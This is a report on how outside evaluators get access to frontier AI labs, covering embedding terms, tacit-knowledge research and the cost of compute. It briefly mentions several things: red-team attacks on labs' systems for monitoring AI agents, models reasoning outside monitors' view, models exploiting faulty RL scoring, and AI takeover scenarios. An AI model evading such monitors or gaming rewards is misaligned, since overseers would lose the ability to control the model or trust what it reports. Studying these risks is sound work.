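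Still, METR has done substantial reviews without a permanent place in a lab's office. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed both the company's redactions and its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR complained that a survey of how people used the model had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, so it provided little evidence about risk. A reviewer with the documents and enough expertise could have made that criticism remotely.

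Other work requires direct access to a live system. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later spent another three attacking OpenAI's with a Redwood colleague. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. Even here, permission to attack the systems was the essential requirement, though it surely helped to have the people who built them within reach.

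### The September pledges and the fight over publication

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models and pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have editorial independence.

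At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies. It lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. The evaluators had meanwhile published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

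Negotiations went less smoothly than the pledges suggested. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one precaution under discussion was to have lab employees watch the embedded teams work.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies leave the companies with a good deal of power over the reports.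 Facts about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, so a company with the right to remove confidential information could remove that evidence.

Anthropic softened its position within days, at least towards some evaluators. Its talks with them had progressed by 8 October, and a week later it announced its terms with METR.

### The terms compared

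The table shows three of the arrangements. METR's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The terms for Apollo come from NPR and from Apollo's own statements, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds the limit on which researchers Transluce can consult.

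| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
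| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; with others, only after informing OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
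| If they disagree | METR can question a redaction in public | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can say if redactions affected its conclusions |

METR has the best terms of the three. Reuters mentions no end date for its stay. Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, but accounts differ on whether METR can't see these things or just can't publish them. Reuters' fuller report calls them off limits, while an earlier version on CNA lists them as grounds for redaction. The difference could matter for architecture, since a new design might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

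METR is also the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

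OpenAI offers each assessor a separate arrangement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access and resources the two sides agree on. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its tools to watch and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

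METR can see almost as much as an employee can at Anthropic, but only one training run at OpenAI. It is based across the bay from both companies, and the difference in access comes entirely from what each company agreed to.

Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but their agreement bars them from publishing any results about such models. One of the main reasons for embedding evaluators was to learn about models before release, yet the public won't hear what Transluce learns about these. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the company's safety work, will get the full report. Transluce will also disclose which requests for further access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's and expects a broader assessment in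 early 2027.

The rule on what Apollo may take from conversations is almost as important. If an engineer tells Apollo about the monitor that was off in August, Apollo can't report it until OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined. Conversations with staff are the best argument for working inside the company, but under this rule they give Apollo leads more than evidence.

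### What insiders' data has already changed

OpenAI's programme is too new to have shown much, and Transluce's team was not due to start until December. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is the best indication of what such work can produce. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work behind the report began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

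Over 11 weeks, METR studied confidential data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR called this figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

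An outsider would have struggled to reach this result. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The internal models' scores rule that out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, careful readers could already have known part of the news, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

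The interviews and staff polls are harder to interpret. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, which was one of its objections to Anthropic's survey in May. The test scores are firmer evidence, and also the part Anthropic could most easily have sent to an office abroad.

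Anthropic then removed much of METR's reasoning from the public version. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the cuts took out most of the argument for the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up too. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers without the evidence can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

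The November report was unfavourable to its host, Anthropic. In August, the company had said it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of its progress, a threshold at which it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. After reading the report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold.

### Staff contact, numbers and money

Most of the criticism concerns OpenAI, because Altman had promised so much. Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would let an evaluator compare what employees tell her with what they tell each other.

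OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. None of this contradicts Von Arx, since the assessors can see a lot but OpenAI chooses what they see. Transluce describes its own terms the same way, and this access falls short of what Altman promised.

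Mother Jones was harsher and doubted that an assessment can be independent if the company approves team members and decides whom they may interview. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms break Altman's promise, but he thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors, and he is glad the work is happening at all. Employees may also be nervous about talking to outsiders after OpenAI dismissed three colleagues. Two of the three blame their contacts with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

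A different objection to Anthropic's arrangement is that six people are too few. The company compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs answered that large banks get whole teams of examiners and follow procedures that have had decades to mature. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

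The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to Krell's worry. The researchers had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access makes this problem worse unless the evaluators also get more people or better tools. Remote staff could do some of the reading if the company let them, which is another reason not to require all the work to be done on site in San Francisco.

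The most direct question about an evaluator's independence is who pays it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

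Anthropic's first named partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture plainly does. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled. Goodfire's case is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's, but he also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

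An evaluator who takes no money from the company still depends on it for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood have been unusually frank about this. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that, beyond the redacted material, their edits in response to OpenAI's comments removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A right of entry that the company could not withdraw would relieve that pressure, but working closer to the company would not. None of the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI is based on such a right.

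## Unwritten knowledge in frontier model development

The people who train frontier models know things that no document contains, so an evaluator with a company laptop cannot learn everything they know by reading the company's documents. Supporters of working near the labs say that this know-how passes mainly between people who work together. Sociologists have studied how such knowledge spreads in laboratory physics and weapons design since the 1970s, and their evidence is better than any yet available for AI.

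### Skills, unwritten facts and secrets

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He summed it up by saying "we can know more than we can tell", as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions. Polanyi also had a political motive, since he opposed state planning of science and thought knowledge this personal could never belong to a government.

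People who talk about the tacit knowledge inside AI labs often also mean unrecorded facts and secrets. Some facts go unrecorded because nobody had time to write them down or because they seemed unimportant. For example, an engineer may know that a certain dataset makes training unstable, and could say so in one sentence. Secrets may be written down in great detail, in files that outsiders can't open.

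A newcomer picks up a skill by practising alongside someone who has it, so she needs to work with that person, not just live in the same city. An engineer can email her an unwritten fact, but only if she knows to ask for it or the engineer thinks to mention it. Chance conversations help with facts she wouldn't have known to ask for. She can learn a secret only if its owner agrees to share it or an employee breaks a promise to keep it.

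### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) used it to trace how know-how spreads. The device was small and fairly cheap, and it either worked or didn't, so it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser. He toured them and interviewed their staff, and later did the same at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

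Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory whose laser already worked, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

Some of the missing knowledge was mundane. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a physicist who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

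The experts didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that these had to be cut very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

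Distance had little to do with who learned from whom. The British universities got almost no help from one another and learned instead from a government laboratory or from North America. The one Scottish university relied on Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same research group under the same supervisor, years earlier. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, eleven grew out of earlier dealings or some personal connection, and four involved a person spending a long period at another laboratory. When he told the universities about one another's projects, they still made no new contacts. They saw each other as competitors, and visitors tended to get honest answers but no information they hadn't asked for.

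The study therefore supports network proximity much more than geographic proximity. The study is small, and Collins warned that the field was not typical of science. He chose a new experimental technique because its unwritten knowledge would be easy to see.

### Three weeks of visits between Moscow and Glasgow

Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors that ring for a long time when struck, because such mirrors add less noise at the frequencies they measure. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Western laboratories tried to repeat the measurement but never reached 100 million, and some scientists began to doubt the Russian results.

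*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes how a Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In the summer of 1998, its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The group then spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending a piece of sapphire he had left behind, and failed again. He checked his notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. When he returned in 1999 with another piece, they measured a Q above 100 million within a week. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without the Russian.

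During the visits, the Glasgow group learned to use a shorter suspension and to pump down to the best vacuum only for the final runs, which saved hours. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after the result seemed to have settled. The thread holding the crystal needed a film of grease, and the Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book, but they couldn't convey the right amount in words. One of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied this and discovered that only some people's skin produced suitable grease.

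Most of this could have been written down once somebody realised it mattered, and Collins recorded much of it in his article. He distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can transmit, among them concealed tricks, details whose importance only one side has noticed, and things a person has to see or feel. The fifth is knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as how people form correct sentences in their native language. It doesn't seem to have played any part in the exchange between Moscow and Glasgow.

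Collins suggests a partial remedy that takes almost no effort. Scientists could report how many attempts an experiment took the first time and how many it usually takes now, so that others know how long to persevere. A research group that publishes an AI training method could likewise report how many of its runs failed.

Nobody relocated to learn the measurement. The two groups spent about three weeks together over two summers, and one person could then take the skill to California. An Australian group also briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, so even visits were not strictly necessary.

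### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. Drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and weapons designers' recollections, they argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors to the existing designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A later generation could bring them back, but only by repeating much of the original learning.

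The main evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took to copy the bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support to copy it, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

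These delays don't isolate the effect of missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis offers a cleaner comparison from within the United States. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first laboratory, at Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. But they were also trying out new designs and materials, which accounts for some of the failure.

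Another American experiment suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They could send written descriptions of tests, through an intermediary, to anonymous bomb designers. The students produced a design, which is much less than a working weapon, and they had expert feedback, but they got it without having to meet an expert.

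Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but probably doesn't stop it. He adds that such knowledge can become less important over time. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Similarly, an AI technique can require less tacit knowledge once someone puts it into a free software library.

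### What is unwritten in a training run

Much of what an AI developer makes is code and data, which anyone with the files can copy exactly. This makes AI know-how easier to transfer, at least to those who can get the files, than laser-building, where a research group might have to guess the length of a wire. The remaining know-how is judgement about which experiments to run, which data to include and what to do when something goes wrong.

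Meta let outsiders see some of this knowledge when it published its training logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each weight changes at every step. Other engineers can learn from the logbook what to try, but on their next run they must still decide whether a sudden jump in the error will pass by itself or waste a week of compute. OPT-175B is now a very old model, and developers rarely publish anything so candid about their current ones.

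*Tülu 3*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a more recent example from outside the frontier labs. It covered post-training, the later rounds of training. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, describes the experience in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The work ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Because the team already had recipes from earlier versions, it spent little of that time catching up on internal know-how and more on integrating new resources from outside. A group starting from nothing would presumably have needed longer, but this team had built its skill through its own projects, some 1,100 kilometres from San Francisco. Lambert also planned to ask friends at frontier labs how typical his experience was, which requires contacts at the labs but not moving closer to them.

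Part of the work on reinforcement learning now happens outside the labs. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies have emerged to sell environments to AI labs. Some hire overseas developers to build copies of websites, such as food-delivery sites, for models to practise on. These copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. An outside safety researcher could learn a good deal about how environments work, and how models cheat in them, from such a supplier or by building an environment herself.

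She would learn less about what a particular model had picked up from them. Labs keep the records of models' attempts and feed them into later rounds of training, so two labs that buy the same website can end up with very different models. Someone who wants to know why one of these models exploits a faulty scoring program needs that lab's records. General experience with reinforcement learning would help her interpret those records but can't replace them.

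Language models may reduce the need for apprenticeship. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that language models can infer unwritten knowledge from experts' decisions and explain it in a way that helps novices. If the method works for training runs, a lab could turn years of records of its engineers' decisions into a manual. The lab's own new employees would probably benefit first, since the lab would own both the records and the manual.

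### Knowledge of the safety field itself

Safety researchers also need to know what other safety researchers think, including which ideas no longer seem promising and which experiments failed without being reported. Collins later argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to communities instead of individuals, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. On this view, a person learns what a community takes for granted by spending time in it, which may be the best argument for working in Berkeley.

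One practitioner, who had last spent much time in the Bay Area in September 2023, arranged a few weeks at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, partly to learn how technical safety work had changed since then. The practitioner then thought it would be quicker to ask in the office's Slack channel, and did. In a short thread, colleagues reported growing interest in AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. They also described better "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them, and more work on testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. The practitioner posted the answers on a public forum with the contributors' permission.

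This was mostly unwritten fact, and one person got it written down just by asking. The questioner had access to a channel full of well-informed people, which a student in Nairobi lacks, but somebody in the channel could have asked for her. One contributor also mentioned rumours of unsuccessful, apparently unpublished experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. A researcher who hasn't heard such a rumour could spend months repeating a failed experiment. But the rumour could also mislead her, because she may drop a good idea over a badly run experiment she can't examine.

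*Big Picture AI Safety*, a larger project motivated by the same problem, reports 17 interviews with safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. It was published by the research organisation FAR AI. The interviewer explains that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. The experts answered standard questions about when AI might match people at almost all economically valuable mental work, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what the safety community had got wrong.

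They disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first such system would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Several criticised the field for being insular or lacking independent thought. A newcomer who has lunch with one group in Berkeley might therefore mistake that group's opinions for the whole field's.

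The interviews covered only 17 people, none of them from MIRI, one of the field's oldest organisations, which several participants criticised. Most interviews were written up one to four months later, and one early interview was written up after a year. Researchers can share their views sooner over lunch, which matters to someone choosing her next project. But anyone can read the interviews, including people who have no chance to talk to the participants in person.

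### How methods spread anyway

The best evidence against the need for proximity comes from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it had done this. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which by its own tests performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a technical report that described its method and two approaches that had not worked, a kind of detail laboratories usually leave out.

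OpenAI had still helped DeepSeek by proving that the approach could work. One physicist told Collins that lining up a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it could. Likewise, a developer that has seen a rival succeed can keep going through months of failure.

R1 is weaker evidence about safety researchers than about developers. DeepSeek had experienced engineers and a great deal of compute, while a safety group with five members may have neither. The case also concerns general methods, while evaluators often need details of a particular training run, such as what data OpenAI used for its latest model. Even DeepSeek did not release its training data. For general methods, a good technical report is as useful to a researcher in Edinburgh as to one in Berkeley, and either can try the methods on open-weight models, though these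 trail the best closed ones.

Know-how also travels when people change jobs. In the 1930s, the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington. According to Dennis, he brought in a graduate from Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented the machine, to make sure it would work. Similarly, a safety organisation anywhere can hire a former lab engineer, who can then teach her new colleagues. Such a person may be easier to find in the Bay Area, and economists have measured local flows of knowledge in other industries. Her knowledge will also go out of date, so the organisation will need to hire again or stay in touch with people who still train models.

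California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but an engineer who changes jobs is still legally bound to keep her old employer's trade secrets. Her duty of confidentiality is the same whether she is talking to a neighbour in Berkeley or a stranger in Nairobi. She might let something slip at a party, but a safety researcher who heard it would struggle to verify it and could not safely publish it.

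## Compute: who is allotted it matters more than where it stands

An engineer who leaves a lab keeps her know-how but loses access to the processors she ran her experiments on. Most researchers never see those processors. They log in over a network, send a program to a queue and read the results on a laptop, whether the machines are next door or in another country.

Researchers don't need to be near the processors they use, although the processors in a large training run usually need to be near one another because they constantly exchange results. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a command from San Francisco to Indiana, some 3,000 kilometres away, and its reply take at least 0.03 seconds in total. The round trip from London takes about twice as long, which makes no difference to a job that runs all night. A one-terabyte file takes a little over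 two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

### Indiana, Tennessee and Texas

The largest AI data centres are far from the people who use them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the true order may differ.

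A safety researcher who moved from San Francisco to Abilene would live near an enormous amount of compute but have no more access to it than before. Even the owner of a data center may not use its machines. For example, Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

A company that controls processors must divide them among its teams, and its own safety researchers can lose out. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never come close to providing the promised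 share. OpenAI may divide its compute differently now.

### The bill for a trillion-parameter model

How much compute an outsider needs depends on what she wants to do. If she wants to study a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, about the size of some large open-weight models, she needs 1.05 terabytes of memory just to hold the parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to GMI Cloud's *Where to Rent H200 GPUs* (2026). Eight of them hold 1.128 terabytes, which leaves only 78 gigabytes for what the model computes as it runs. That is barely enough, and she would need more processors for long texts or many conversations at once.

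Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory. With a standard method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 for the weight itself
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for two running averages that the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, uses to decide how far to move it

The total is 16.8 terabytes, or 120 H200s, before counting any activations. A real training run would therefore need more.

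Another method uses less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If these amount to 1% of the model, they need about 0.17 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Training then takes about 1.2 terabytes in total, plus activations, which should fit on two machines with eight H200s each. This method is enough for many experiments, though the results may differ from those of full fine-tuning.

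In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gave a rate of $47.76 an hour for a machine with eight H200s. At that rate, the minimum costs are:

| Task | H200s | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 8 | $1,100 | $34,000 |
| Train a small set of added weights | 16 | $2,300 | $69,000 |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 120 | $17,200 | $516,000 |

The rate was the same in Northern California, London, Mumbai and São Paulo. Californian customers paid 10% more than those in London for another version of the machine. A small group with a grant could afford to run the model for a month, but a month of full fine-tuning would cost more than many such groups spend on salaries.

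Prices have also been rising. In January, ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that the same machine had gone from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. By August it cost 38% more than at the start of the year. Even customers with money may not find a large cluster. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a firm that helps AI labs find processors to rent, compared the search to trying to buy drugs.

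### What outsiders can get for free

Public programmes give researchers time on government-funded supercomputers. They usually measure it in GPU-hours, each being one GPU used for one hour. At AWS's August rate for an H200, 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $60,000.

| Programme | Award per project | Use within | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR research projects | Set case by case | 12 months | Eligible organisations based in the US |
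| UK: Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | UK organisations |
| UK: Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Small and medium UK organisations |
| UK: AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | UK organisations working in priority sciences |
| EU: Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Small companies and start-ups |
| EU: Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | Mainly industrial users |

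The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), is the most welcoming to safety work. NSF, the government science agency that leads it, gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the first call for proposals in 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still lists interpretability, security and trust among the programme's main areas. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, hear back within three months and must publish their results openly. Anthropic and OpenAI also provide access to their models through the programme.

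In January, NAIRR's federally supported systems included 1,360 processors from the generation that includes the H100 and H200, along with older and more specialised ones. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that about 900 research teams and educators used the programme in its first two and a half years. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme permanently.

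NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, Northeastern University in Boston is building this service so that American researchers can explore the internal computations of large language models. The computations run on a cluster in Illinois.

Britain has a larger single machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 processors. Successful applicants through the Gateway route should get access about a month after applying, though the funding agency allocates some of the computing time by lottery, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The suggested topics include resistance to attacks and explanations of a model's decisions. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also lists a Rapid Access route for smaller organisations. The much larger awards in *AI open access call* (2026) were for fields such as fusion energy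 and medical research. A safety project might have qualified under "AI for scientific discovery", but safety was not a priority. The government can pause a project's access when it needs the machine for something urgent.

The European Union is fastest at allotting compute to companies. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, promises approval within four working days in *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Its *AI Factories Access Calls* offers larger allocations to projects that need them. Scientists have a separate route, with about a month of peer review (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

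Charities and developers provide some compute too. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, began lending time on its cluster to outside safety researchers in 2023. Developers that offer hosted fine-tuning run it on their own machines, which spares outsiders the cost of renting a cluster.

Geography matters again for these programmes, because most require applicants to belong to an organisation in the right country. NAIRR requires every user to work through an organisation physically based in the United States. Researchers in Berkeley and Ohio can both apply, and living near a lab doesn't improve their chances, but a student in Nairobi would be turned away.

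The awards are still small by the labs' standards. The largest award in the British call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would keep 160 processors busy for a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, enough to provide that many GPU-hours in about 14 hours. The EU is planning "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, but these are for developing, training and running AI models, and safety researchers would still need to be allotted a share.

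### If AI agents do the research

A newer argument for working inside a lab is that AI agents may soon do much of the research. A safety team's output would then depend on how good its agents are and how many experiments they can run. Developers have unreleased models and far more processors than any outside group, so their safety teams could get more done even if outside researchers are just as good.

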